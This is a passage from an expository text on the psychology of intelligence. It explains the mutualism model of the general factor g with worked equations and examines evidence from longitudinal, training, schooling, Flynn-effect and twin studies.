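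- xᵢ is the present level of capacity i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is its growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help. The authors have in mind mainly biological constraints, such as the size of the brain system that the capacity depends on.
- Mᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from capacity j to capacity i. A positive weight means that j helps i to grow, zero means that it has no effect, and a negative weight means that it gets in the way.

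The term before the plus sign produces an S-shaped growth curve. With a growth rate of 6 and a limit of 3, a capacity at .05 grows by about .3 per unit of time. At 1.5 it grows by 4.5, and at 3 it stops. The term after the plus sign adds the help from the other capacities. If fifteen others have also reached 3 and every weight is .05, they add 13.5 per unit of time to the growth of a capacity that would otherwise have stopped at 3, so it grows past that limit.

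People in the model differ in their starting levels, growth rates and limits. The weights are the same for everyone, so they cannot explain why one person does better than another.

### Three simulated populations

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people at a time, each with 16 capacities. The limits averaged 3, with a standard deviation of .5. They let every capacity grow until it stopped, and then analysed the final levels as if they were test scores. They did this under three sets of assumptions:

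| Simulation | A person's 16 limits | Weights | Correlations between capacities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Independent | 0 | Near 0 | None |
| Shared limits | Correlated at .5 | 0 | Near .5 | One |
| Mutualism | Independent | .05 | Near .5 | One |

The shared-limits simulation represents the usual theory of *g*, in which something, perhaps a feature of the whole brain, gives the same people high limits for every capacity. In the mutualism simulation, a person with a high limit for one capacity is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for another. Yet its results look much the same, with all 16 capacities loading highly on a single factor.

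### Working out the correlation by hand

A capacity is at rest when its growth is zero. Setting the growth equation to zero and simplifying shows that a capacity's resting level equals its own limit plus .05 times the sum of the other fifteen resting levels. In what follows, x is one capacity's resting level, K is its limit and S is the total of all sixteen resting levels.

1. The other fifteen levels add up to S − x, so x = K + .05(S − x). Rearranged, this is 1.05x = K + .05S.
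2. Adding up all sixteen equations of this kind gives 1.05S = (the sum of all K) + .8S, so S is 4 times the sum of all K.
3. Putting this back into step 1 gives x = (K + 0.2 × the sum of all K) / 1.05.

If all of a person's limits are 3, they add up to 48, and each capacity settles at (3 + 9.6) / 1.05 = 12, four times what it would have reached alone. Growth rates and starting levels do not appear in the formula, so in this model they affect the course of a child's development but not the final levels.

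The correlation between two capacities follows from step 3. Dividing by 1.05 doesn't affect it, so each level can be treated as 1.2 times its own limit plus 0.2 times each of the other fifteen. If every limit has a variance of 1, the variance of a level is 1.2² + 15 × 0.2², or 2.04. The two capacities' own limits contribute 2 × 1.2 × 0.2, or .48, to the covariance between their levels, and the other fourteen limits contribute 14 × 0.2², or .56. The covariance is therefore 1.04, and the correlation is 1.04 / 2.04, or about .51.

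### The same total by different routes

The sum of the limits enters into every capacity and predicts how well a person does overall. A defender of *g* might therefore say that this sum is *g*, although it combines unrelated things and people can reach the same sum in different ways.

Three people with different limits can have the same total level. Ines has a limit of 4 for each of four memory capacities and 3 for each of the other twelve. Omar has a limit of 4 for each of four language capacities and 3 for each of the others. Kate has a limit of 3.25 for all sixteen. Each person's limits add up to 52, and their levels add up to 208, compared with 192 for the average person. Ines reaches a level of 13.7 on each memory capacity and 12.8 on each of the others. Omar reaches 13.7 on each language capacity and 12.8 on each of the others, and Kate reaches 13 on all sixteen.

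All three are above the average of 12 on every capacity. Ines's limits for language are exactly average, but her language is better than most people's because her memory helped it to grow. A researcher looking for a biological advantage that all three share would not find one. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore count the long failure to find a biological basis for *g* as support for theories like theirs. This inference is reasonable but limited, because searches can also fail when researchers look in the wrong place.

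The equation also implies that raising the limit of one capacity by 1 would raise that capacity by 1.14 and each of the others by .19. Practice that raised a capacity's current level without changing any limit or weight would have no lasting effect, because the level would fall back to where it was.

### How much depends on the weights

The authors call their result very robust. They got similar correlations when they drew each weight at random from a distribution with a mean of .05 and a standard deviation of .03, which made about 5 per cent negative. Many weights could also be zero. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* adds that links can be weak or one-way, because one capacity can affect another through a third.

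Varying the individual weights around their average barely changes the result, but changing the average does. With equal weights of .04, the same arithmetic gives a correlation of .26, and with .06 it gives .87. At about .067 the capacities never stop growing, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Any positive weight below that point makes the correlations positive, but they come out near .5 because the average weight was set at .05. The authors describe that value as arbitrary, and nobody has measured these weights in people.

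People might also differ in the overall strength of their links. Someone with average limits whose weights were all .055 would settle at about 17 on every capacity instead of 12. Such differences would be a single cause of doing well at everything, much like Garlick's plasticity, even though the capacities also helped one another.

### Getting a hierarchy

A single factor does not fully describe real test scores. To imitate this, van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 capacities into four groups of four. They set the weights at .08 within a group and .02 between groups, and kept all the limits independent.

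A model with four factors fit the results, but models with one, two or three did not. The four factors were correlated, and a single factor above them accounted for those correlations. The simulation thus produced the familiar hierarchy of tests, broad abilities and *g*, although it contained no *g*. By the resting-state equation, the correlations were low, about .25 within a group and .13 between groups, but larger weights would raise them. If there were no links between the groups, their factors would be independent, much as Howard Gardner supposed his intelligences to be.

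In one simulation, a capacity had the highest loading because it strongly helped all the others, and in another because all the others strongly helped it. A factor analyst who saw only the loadings could not tell a capacity that drives development from one that benefits from it. This also casts doubt on what psychologists often assume, that a test with a high loading must be close to the source of *g*.

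### When the correlations cannot decide

In the mutualism simulation, every pair of capacities should correlate .51. A factor model in which every test has a loading of .714 predicts the same correlation for every pair (.714 × .714 = .51). Because the two models imply exactly the same correlations, testing more people would not help anyone choose between them. The authors say the same is true of some versions with a hierarchy.

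Some versions of mutualism produce correlations that no single factor could. If the sixteen capacities were arranged in a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours with weights of .4, the resting-state equation would give correlations of .80 between neighbours and about .05 between capacities on opposite sides. Real test scores show nothing like this pattern. Correlations can therefore rule out some kinds of mutualism, though not the kinds that resemble a factor model.

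In *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016), Joost Kruis and Gunter Maris showed that three explanations of right-or-wrong scores can be statistically equivalent: a common cause, mutual influence, and a common effect. The common effect is the least familiar. Suppose a researcher recruits pupils from only two schools, one that admits children who are good at both mathematics and languages and one for children who struggle with both. The two abilities will correlate in that sample even if they are unrelated among children in general, because both affected which children were recruited.

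### Networks of facts and procedures

Mutualism does not specify what the capacities are. In 2019 Alexander Savi, van der Maas and two colleagues proposed a more detailed network, whose parts are single facts and procedures, such as 7 + 7 = 14 or counting on one's fingers. *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) calls the theory "wired intelligence" and applies it especially to crystallised ability.

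Each person has their own network of items, each of which they have either mastered or not. Any two items are either linked or not, and the only strict rule is that linked items must be both mastered or both not mastered. If a boy works out 2 + 2 and 2 + 3 by counting, both sums are linked to his counting, while a sum he has learned by heart may have no links. If he adds 1 instead of 10 whenever a sum includes a number in the teens, he will get a whole cluster of linked sums wrong.

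The rule comes from a model in statistical physics, and two items are enough to show what it does. An arrangement in which the items are linked and in the same state gets a weight of θ (theta). One in which they are linked but in different states gets 0, and one in which they are not linked gets 1 − θ. If θ is one half, six arrangements are possible and all are equally likely:

- linked, with both items mastered or neither (two arrangements);
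- not linked, with both mastered, neither, only the first or only the second (four arrangements).

The items are in the same state in four of the six arrangements. Someone who has mastered one item therefore has a two-thirds chance of having mastered the other, and the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3, or one third. The same reasoning applies in a larger network to any two items that a chain of links might connect, so all the correlations are positive. Savi and colleagues generated 1,000 networks of 96 items in four subject areas, making links within an area much more likely than links between areas. The correlations were all positive and highest within each area, as they are in real test batteries.

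They also let networks develop from an identical start, with nothing mastered and no links. By chance alone, the simulated people drifted apart in how much they had mastered, and then the gaps stabilised. A game with marbles shows how this can happen. An urn starts with one white and one black marble, and a player repeatedly draws one at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is white, the chance of white on the next is already two thirds. Urns that all start like this settle at very different proportions of white.

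Savi and colleagues acknowledge that the networks represent a system at rest, and that adding new items as a child learns can break the rule that guarantees positive correlations. Neither theory yet specifies what the parts of its network, or the links between them, correspond to in a real person. It is also unclear whether gaps between children generally widen as they do in the simulation, since some studies find that they close.

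The two models also share a limit. Their correlations come out positive because the modellers put in links that are mostly or entirely positive. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic, or for memory and strategies, but finding out whether it holds for most pairs of capacities requires studying children rather than running simulations.

### Gignac's criticisms

Mutualism holds that capacities become correlated by helping one another develop, so the general factor should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. Gilles Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2014), estimating the factor's strength in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. That strength rose slightly until about the age of ten, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the results did not confirm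 mutualism, while noting important limitations.

The correlations could have formed before the age of two and a half. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of babies aged seven and twelve months whose scores on different tasks correlated much less than older children's do. In 2006 they had also noted that there was little evidence of a long period in which *g* strengthens, and they showed that raising every weight from .05 to .065 makes that period very short. But they do not mention that, with weights of .065, the resting-state equation gives a final correlation of .99 between any two capacities, which is far higher than the correlations between real abilities. At least with equal weights, it is hard for the model to produce a general factor that both appears early and is moderate in strength.

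Gignac's finding that the general factor is already at nearly full strength in three-year-olds counts against the shared-limits form of *g* theory as well as against mutualism. In the shared-limits simulation, the general factor also started weak and became stronger, because a young child's levels depend mostly on starting points and growth rates, and the limits matter only later. The finding fits better with a common cause that acts from the start.

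Gignac made his other criticism in 2016. As van der Maas and colleagues described it in 2017, he thought that if broad abilities help each other, a single factor would be very unlikely to account for all the correlations among them. Some pairs of abilities should help each other more than others do, so those pairs should still be positively correlated after *g* is removed. He looked for these remaining correlations in several data sets and did not find them.

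Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied in *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) with simulations showing that the main premise of this argument is wrong. The hand calculation above shows why for the simplest case. When every weight is .05, a single factor reproduces every correlation exactly, leaving no residual. Random weights gave much the same result. Gignac's data are evidence against arrangements like the ring, which limits what the links could be like, but not against mutualism as such.

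The two sides also disagree about which theory is simpler. A *g* theorist needs one cause, whereas sixteen capacities have 240 possible links, and a theory that can adjust each one separately could fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that their theory can work with very few adjustable numbers, such as the single .05 or the pair .08 and .02, and that *g* seems simple only because nobody has explained what it is. This reply is fair for the simulations, but it will be less so once researchers try to fit the theory to real tests, because nobody seriously thinks that all the links in a mind are equally strong.

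### What a simulation can prove

Like Thomson's bonds model, the mutualism simulation shows that a strong general factor does not require a common cause. It also fits better than the bonds model with brain injuries that destroy one capacity and spare another. Two capacities can be correlated because one helped the other grow years ago, even if they no longer depend on each other. Short-term memory, for example, is essential for learning a skill but may hardly matter once the skill is automatic.

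But the simulation does not prove that human *g* has no single cause, because the shared-limits simulation had one and gave the same correlations. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, a reply to the suggestion that *g* depends on the parts of cells that supply energy, goes further and argues that network models "obviate the need to find a single unifying factor". The correlations no longer require such a factor, but researchers may still find one, just as a doctor may find that a patient's fever is caused by malaria even though many other things can cause fevers.

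The explanations can also be true together. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues combined them in one model, in which capacities strengthen one another, each test draws on several capacities, and a few central processes have stronger links than the rest. Such a central process would correlate very highly with *g*, so finding one, as trait theorists had hoped to, could also be consistent with a network model.

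Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the best evidence against their mutualism model would be a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. A strong general factor in infancy would also count against it, as would a correlation between early infant performance and adult intelligence. Repeated tests of the same children can also help compare the theories, because mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one capacity will afterwards grow faster in others. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, a mutualism model fitted the children's scores better than a *g* model did.

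## What following and training people shows

Researchers have tried to distinguish between theories of *g* that predict the same correlations by testing the same people repeatedly, sometimes from infancy to adulthood, and by measuring how training and extra schooling affect test scores.

### From infancy to the age of thirty

In 1985 researchers in Colorado began enrolling baby twins in a study that is still running. Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues analysed data from 1,098 of them in *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* (2025). At seven and nine months, the babies did simple tasks while examiners recorded, among other things, whether they preferred a new toy to a familiar one and how well they stayed on task. These two measures each accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance in general ability at about age 29 (correlations of .16 and .18). All seven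 infant measures together accounted for about 13 per cent, according to CU Boulder's *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?* (2025).

Test scores predict later scores much better as children get older. *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that from the age of seven, the twins' general scores correlated between .72 and .86 with their scores at later ages. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* (Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith, 2017) gives similar figures for correlations with IQ at 17, which rise from .16 for scores at age one to .44 at three and a half, .67 at six and .77 at eight.

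Part of the difference arises because babies are hard to test. Suppose random error makes up half the variance in an infant measure and a tenth of the variance in the adult test. Perfect measurement would then raise a correlation of .18 to about .27, which is still low. In *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) combined 205 studies of 87,408 people and found that stability rises steeply through childhood and levels off at about 20. The pattern remained when they corrected for test reliability.

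Such a weak correlation between infant performance and adult intelligence is only slight evidence against mutualism. It does not refute the view that intelligence is a single trait either, because a baby who can't yet talk has little reasoning or vocabulary for such a trait to affect.

Other abilities are about as stable in adulthood as *g*. For people tested at age 20 and again five years later, Breit and colleagues estimate a correlation of .80 for general ability and .76 for all abilities taken together. In later adulthood, the correlations are .84 for general ability, .85 for acquired knowledge and .82 for processing speed. A total over many tests should be somewhat more stable than its parts anyway, because errors on the separate tests partly cancel out. These figures therefore give little reason to think that *g* is more permanent than, say, the size of a person's vocabulary.

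High stability could come from genes, from homes and schools that stay much the same, or from knowledge that makes it easier to learn more. Using twin and adoption studies, Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) attribute almost all of the increase in stability during childhood to genetic factors.

### Individual children still change

Many children's IQ scores can change considerably even when the correlation between scores over time is high. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith describe a study in which children's IQs correlated .81 over two years, yet a quarter of the children gained or lost at least nine points. These figures are compatible because, with a correlation of .81 and a standard deviation of 15, the changes have a standard deviation of about nine points (15 × √(2 × .19)).

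This matters when a school uses an early score to label a child. Researchers in Spain found that most children with gifted scores at seven no longer had them by adolescence, and that stable patterns appeared only at about 12, according to PsyPost's *Most children identified as gifted at age 7*. An imperfect correlation between early and later scores would produce much of this change. If the correlation is .72, the best guess for a child who scores 130 is a later score of about 122. Breit and colleagues conclude that scores are stable enough for decisions about individual children only after age seven, and then only for short periods.

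Some of the change in IQ scores is measurement error and some is real. Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith cite brain scans of teenagers whose IQs had changed. Changes in verbal IQ went with changes in grey matter in a region that speech activates, while changes in non-verbal IQ went with changes in a region that finger movements activate. The study was small, but it suggests that verbal and non-verbal ability can change separately, and that the changes are not just day-to-day variation in performance.

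Rinaldi and Karmiloff-Smith explain such changes by neuroconstructivism, the theory that the brain gradually builds its own structure through its activity, within limits set by genes, cells, the body and the surroundings. Each new way of representing the world develops from simpler ones. Brain regions begin with loosely defined functions and become specialised as they interact. The influences on the brain also alter one another. For example, a toddler who learns to walk early can reach and handle more things, which gives the brain more to learn from. On this account, intelligence emerges from all these interactions, and scores settle with age because the influences act most strongly early in life.

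The evidence on stability fits the theory of developing capacities, but it also fits a single trait that takes years to emerge fully. The theory is also compatible with a child's score rising, falling or staying the same, and it doesn't predict which will happen for a given child. To choose between the two views, researchers need predictions about who will improve at what.

### Whether vocabulary helps reasoning to grow

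Mutualism proposes that abilities such as vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow. If so, when two boys have the same reasoning score, the one with the larger vocabulary should make more progress in reasoning over the next year or two.

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested this with 785 people aged 14 to 25. Everyone took a vocabulary test and a test of pattern puzzles, and 566 of them took both again after an average of about a year and a half. The researchers used a change-score model, which treats the later score as the earlier score plus a change and then tries to predict the change:

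change in reasoning = constant + *b* × first reasoning score + *c* × first vocabulary score + an unexplained part

The number *b*, called self-feedback, describes how a person's starting level in reasoning affects their later progress in it. It is usually negative, because people near the top of a test have little room to improve and because people who score high by luck tend to score lower the next time. The number *c*, called coupling, describes how strongly vocabulary predicts progress in reasoning among people who started with equal reasoning scores. A matching equation predicts the change in vocabulary.

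The researchers compared three theories. In *g*-factor theory, a general ability grows and raises both reasoning and vocabulary scores, and neither skill affects the other directly. In Raymond Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should predict gains in vocabulary but not the reverse. In mutualism, each skill should predict gains in the other.

| Theory | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
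|---|---|---|---|
| *g*-factor | 30.1 | 3 | .107 |
| Investment | 26.3 | 3 | .099 |
| Mutualism | 0.1 | 2 | .000 |

Chi-square measures the mismatch between a model and the data. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways the data could have contradicted the model, and when a model fits, chi-square is usually about as large as that number. RMSEA is the mismatch per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. Values below .05 count as good and values above .08 as poor. The mutualism model fit much better than its two rivals. By another measure, which adjusted for its extra complexity, it was about 20 million times as likely as either rival to be the best of the three.

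These figures make the mutualism model look better supported than it was. With only two tests on two occasions, the data could contradict only two of its assumptions. These were that age has no direct effect on gains in vocabulary or on gains in reasoning once the first scores are known. The near-perfect fit supports those assumptions but is very little evidence of coupling. The comparison with investment theory is better evidence, because the two models differ only in the path from vocabulary to gains in reasoning, and removing that path made the fit much worse.

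The *g*-factor model also did better when Kievit and colleagues let age affect the two test scores directly, and not only through *g* as they had at first. Mutualism's lead on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure that penalises complicated models, fell from 29 to 7. A lead of 7 converts to odds of roughly 35 to 1, which still clearly favour mutualism but are far lower than 20 million to 1.

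The effects were modest. Vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning with a coefficient of .20, and reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary with a coefficient of .14, which correspond to about 4 and 2 per cent of the variance in gains. The gains were also small, with the average reasoning score rising from 29.0 to 29.6 out of about 35 and the average vocabulary score from 58.6 to 59.0.

Coupling between two skills may be direct or indirect. Kievit and colleagues suggest that words may help people break a puzzle into parts and remember them, but also that teachers may notice pupils with large vocabularies and put them in harder classes, where their reasoning improves for other reasons. They think *g* and mutualism most likely both play a part, with development amplifying early differences.

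### A replication with younger children

Kievit and colleagues predicted that coupling would be stronger earlier in life, when abilities grow faster. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* tested the prediction with 227 children who took the same vocabulary and reasoning tests at about six, seven and eight. Vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning with coefficients of .33 and .45 for the two years, and reasoning predicted gains in vocabulary with coefficients of .22 and .28.

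The third round of data made this a more demanding test. The mutualism model fit well, with a chi-square of 9.8 on eight degrees of freedom. To check whether their method was biased towards mutualism, the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of scores from a *g*-factor model. The method correctly preferred the *g*-factor model in 999 of them.

Measurement error could still produce some of the coupling. A girl with an excellent vocabulary but a mediocre reasoning score may have had a bad day with the puzzles, and if so, she will seem to make unusual progress by the next test. The researchers got nearly the same results after adjusting for how consistently each test measures a child within one session, but that adjustment does not remove the effect of a bad day.

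Two tests also provide only weak evidence for a theory of all mental abilities. The replication cites similar results in arithmetic, where Abe Hofman and colleagues found coupling between counting and addition, and between multiplication and division. It also notes that studies of other abilities have found coupling along many, but not all, of the possible paths, which mutualism allows.

### Four studies of how children change

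Demetriou and colleagues looked at more abilities and found much less evidence of coupling. They report four studies together, including the three-year study in Cyprus in which children's standing on *g* was steady but their gains were not. They asked whether children's development is ergodic, meaning roughly that the pattern of differences among people matches the pattern of changes within one person. Rolling a die is ergodic, since a thousand people who roll once get much the same results as one person who rolls a thousand times. Typing is not ergodic, because fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any typist who speeds up will make more.

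| Children | Ages at the start | Times tested | Share of variance on *g* at first test | Correlation of first *g* with later relative progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425 in two Greek cities | 4–17 | 2 | 58% | .117 |
| 268 in Athens | 4–11 | 2 | 67% | .045 |
| 313 in Cyprus | 6–11 | 3 | 62% | .074 |
| 155, during attention training | 5–7 | 3 | 35% | Not comparable |

In the three studies without training, a child's *g* predicted almost none of their relative progress, meaning how much more or less they advanced than others of the same age and starting level. Children with high *g* still improved and generally stayed ahead.

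This result follows partly from the method. When researchers measure a child's progress in memory against what they would expect from the child's first memory score, that score can no longer predict the progress, and *g* is largely a summary of such first scores. But *g* could still have predicted progress if being good at one thing had helped children advance in others. The low correlations are therefore a problem for mutualism as well as for the idea that a general ability drives development.

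The Cyprus study tested mutualism more directly. The researchers looked for effects of attention, memory, inductive reasoning and deductive reasoning on one another over each of the two years, which made 24 possible links. None was reliable after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A child's earlier score in the same area predicted the third year's score at least as well as models that included the other areas.

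This conflicts with the results for vocabulary and reasoning, but less than it seems to, because the Cyprus analysis did not include vocabulary, which may help other abilities more than most abilities do. The sample was large enough that links as strong as those in the younger British children would probably have shown up, but the correction makes weak links easy to miss. Most plausibly, some abilities help others grow at some ages.

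There was some sign of general growth. In the Athens study, one dimension accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in relative gains. It mostly reflected memory, pattern puzzles and the ability to work out how several things are related. In Cyprus, the researchers found only marginal evidence of a common dimension in the first year and none in the second.

Demetriou and colleagues conclude that *g* describes the level a mind has reached, and that a different process brings it to that level. They suggest that *g* may be reflective at any one moment, because several abilities express a common organisation, but formative over a child's history, because many separate advances built that organisation. This is an attractive way to combine the two sides of the dispute, but they have not identified the process. They propose a cycle in which children search for information, compare it, find relations,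 form general ideas and monitor the results. A model that gave these steps a fixed order of priority predicted the third year of the Cyprus study no better than one that assumed each ability would continue much as before.

The paper also needs careful reading because it includes simulated children. The two Greek studies without training tested real children only twice, so the researchers used a computer model to generate eight more years of scores. They also added 875 simulated children to one study and 532 to the other. By the last year of the Athens extension, about 60 per cent of the generated scores lay outside the range of the real children's scores. Demetriou and colleagues call these extensions stress tests, not evidence about more children. All the results above come from tests of real children.

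### Whether training spreads

If training raises *g*, and *g* causes test scores, scores on every test should rise in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. A rise of half a standard deviation in *g* should raise scores by .40 of a standard deviation on a test with a loading of .8, and by .25 on a test with a loading of .5. If training improves only a particular skill, scores should rise only on tests that use that skill. Practice in taking tests should help most with the kinds of question people have practised.

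In Demetriou and colleagues' fourth study, 155 children aged five to seven did 30 sessions of attention tasks, about one every two weeks. In one task, they had to say which of two things is bigger in real life, even when the picture showed it smaller. The researchers tested the children's memory, reasoning, language and mathematics at the start, middle and end. They ran 64 analyses to see whether changes in attention spread to these untrained abilities, and found no reliable effect in any of them. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show how much of the children's progress in attention came from the training. The missing group is less likely to explain the lack of transfer, because growing older would tend to improve the other abilities too. Poor reliability in some of the tests, especially mathematics, could have hidden a small effect.

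The same study gives some evidence that *g* is partly an ability to learn. Children with higher *g* at the start improved in a wider range of abilities during the training. But *g* did not predict how fast they learned the attention tasks.

Adults show much the same lack of transfer. In *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen et al., 2010), 11,430 people practised mental tasks online for six weeks. They improved at the tasks they practised, but not at others, even closely related ones. Other researchers had reported that training working memory raises fluid ability. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) reviewed that research and found no convincing benefit when the comparison group also did some kind of training, which suggests that effort and expectations had produced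 some of the earlier gains.

Much longer training may do a little more. The 101 young adults whose daily scores Schmiedek and colleagues analysed had practised for about a hundred days, and *Hundred Days of Cognitive Training Enhance Broad Cognitive Abilities in Adulthood* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2010) reports small improvements in their reasoning and memory on tasks they had not practised. Since the comparison group did no training, motivation may again explain part of the difference. Even if the training caused all of it, gains this small fall far short of a general increase in intelligence.

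Programmes for very young children have produced larger gains, but these tend to fade. Protzko (2015), in *The environment in raising early intelligence*, combined 39 randomised trials and found that children lost their advantage after the programmes ended. Perhaps the programmes had taught children to do well on tests without affecting *g*. Protzko checked this in *Does the raising IQ-raising g distinction explain the fadeout effect?* (2016), using a programme for 985 children with low birth weight. It had raised *g* itself by the age of three, but the gain still faded by five. So *g* can rise temporarily, as the mutualism equation predicts when practice raises children's present abilities but not their limits, though a trait theorist could equally say that the trait returned to its natural level.

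### An extra year of school

School is a far longer intervention than any training programme, and its effects last better. It is difficult to measure them, because children who score well also tend to stay at school for longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this problem in three ways:

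- Some compared people who had similar scores as children but spent different lengths of time in education. Each extra year went with about 1.2 more IQ points.
- Some used changes in the law that forced pupils to stay at school for longer. Each extra year added about 2.1 points.
- Some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. The difference was about 5.2 points.

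The last figure is probably the largest because these studies tested children while still at school. The evidence from legal changes is especially convincing, since pupils did not choose when they were born or when parliament passed a law. Schooling therefore raises IQ scores, and some of the benefit lasts for decades. Familiarity with tests is unlikely to last that long, so people must have gained some real abilities.

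More schooling could raise test scores without raising *g*. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) examined this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using data from 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The researchers compared a model linking education to *g* with models linking it to particular tests. After allowing for the scores at 11, the best model linked education only to particular tests. Nobody had assigned these people to more or less schooling, so unmeasured differences among them may have affected the result. Still, it fits the idea that school improves several abilities, which then raise the total score, better than the idea that school raises one underlying property.

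### Rising and falling scores across generations

Average scores have also risen across whole populations. Test-makers reset the average to 100 each time they revise a test, which hides any change between generations. The rise shows when people take an old version and outscore its original takers. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined data from nearly four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by about 2.8 points a decade, with fluid ability scores rising by 4.1 points and crystallised ability scores by 2.1.

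Scores for fluid ability rose most, which is odd because they are supposed to depend least on what people have learned. Kievit and colleagues suggest that pattern puzzles may partly depend on learned verbal strategies. Someone who has spent years at school sorting things into categories and looking for rules may find the puzzles more familiar than the test makers intended.

Wicherts and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested whether a rise in the underlying factors could explain the score gains known as the Flynn effect. They compared older and newer groups in five datasets and found that it could not. Scores on some tests had risen more, and on others less, than expected from their factor loadings. The Flynn effect is therefore not simply an increase in *g*, though *g* may have risen somewhat along with particular skills and people's readiness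 to guess.

The rise in IQ scores has slowed or reversed in several rich countries. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied Norwegian men who took tests for military service. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so changes in which families had more children can't explain it.

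Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analysed the scores of 394,378 American adults tested between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, pattern puzzles, and series of letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The participants were volunteers who found the test online, and the kind of person who did so may have changed over the years. But a decline in a single ability would not easily explain why one score rose.

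Some apparent declines in intelligence may reflect outdated test questions rather than a loss of ability. Researchers had reported falling intelligence in France, but in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) re-examined the scores and found that they had fallen only on tests that draw on acquired knowledge. Some questions on those tests had become harder because French culture had changed.

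## What twin and genome studies show

Average test scores have risen and fallen within a few decades, much faster than a population's genes can change. But genes may help explain differences among people of the same generation. Close relatives get more similar scores than distant ones do, and researchers can now compare scores with DNA directly. Most of these studies estimate heritability, a statistic that is easy to misread.

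### Heritability is a ratio

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in one population, at one time, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

The total variance on the IQ scale is 225. If 135 of that is associated with genetic differences, heritability is 135 ÷ 225, or .60. The other 90 is associated with everything else, including measurement error.

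Heritability depends on people's surroundings as well as their genes. If a government made homes and schools so equal that the variance due to environment fell from 90 to 45, heritability would rise to 135 ÷ 180, or .75, without any change in anyone's genes.

A woman with an IQ of 110 needed both her genes and her upbringing for all of her abilities, so a heritability of .60 does not mean that she owes 66 points to one and 44 to the other. Heritability can also be low for a trait that genes build, such as the number of fingers on a hand, if most people who lack a finger lost it in an accident.

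Heritability alone also does not explain differences between groups, such as two generations with different average scores. Even if heritability was high both among people born in 1930 and among those born in 1980, the gap between their average scores could be entirely environmental. The same is true of gaps between countries or social classes.

### The twin estimate

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and have virtually the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other brothers and sisters, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose the IQs of identical twins correlate .80 and those of fraternal twins .50. The simplest twin model attributes these correlations to genes and to the home that both twins share:

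- identical twins: genes + home = .80
- fraternal twins: half of genes + home = .50

Subtracting .50 from .80 leaves .30, which is half of the genetic share. Heritability is therefore 2 × .30, or .60, and the shared home accounts for .20. The remaining .20 comes from whatever makes identical twins in the same home differ, including luck on the day of the test.

This calculation assumes that the surroundings that affect intelligence are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this raises their correlation from .75 to .80, the formula doubles that .05 error and gives a heritability of .60 instead of 2 × (.75 − .50), or .50.

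It also assumes that couples are genetically no more alike than any two people. If clever people tend to marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation, and the formula underestimates heritability. With a genetic correlation of .20 between the parents, the twins' share is (1 + .20) ÷ 2, or .60. The gap of .30 between the identical and fraternal twin correlations then represents 40 per cent of the genetic variance, so heritability is .30 ÷ .40, or .75.

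Couples do resemble each other in this way, at least for education. In *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment*, Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik (2025) analysed the schooling of 1.5 million Norwegians and inferred a genetic correlation of .34 between partners. Similar social backgrounds seemed to explain more of the resemblance than people choosing each other for their qualifications.

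Finally, the model assumes that the effects of genes add up. If one variant helps only in combination with another, identical twins will share the whole combination and fraternal twins often will not, so the formula will overstate heritability. It also counts some of the interplay between genes and surroundings as genetic. These errors could make a twin estimate either too high or too low.

### Heritability rises with age

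Adoption studies also separate the effects of genes from those of the home. When a family adopts two unrelated children, any correlation between their IQs should come from the home, unless the agency deliberately placed similar children together. Researchers can also compare adopted children with their adoptive parents and with the biological parents they never lived with.

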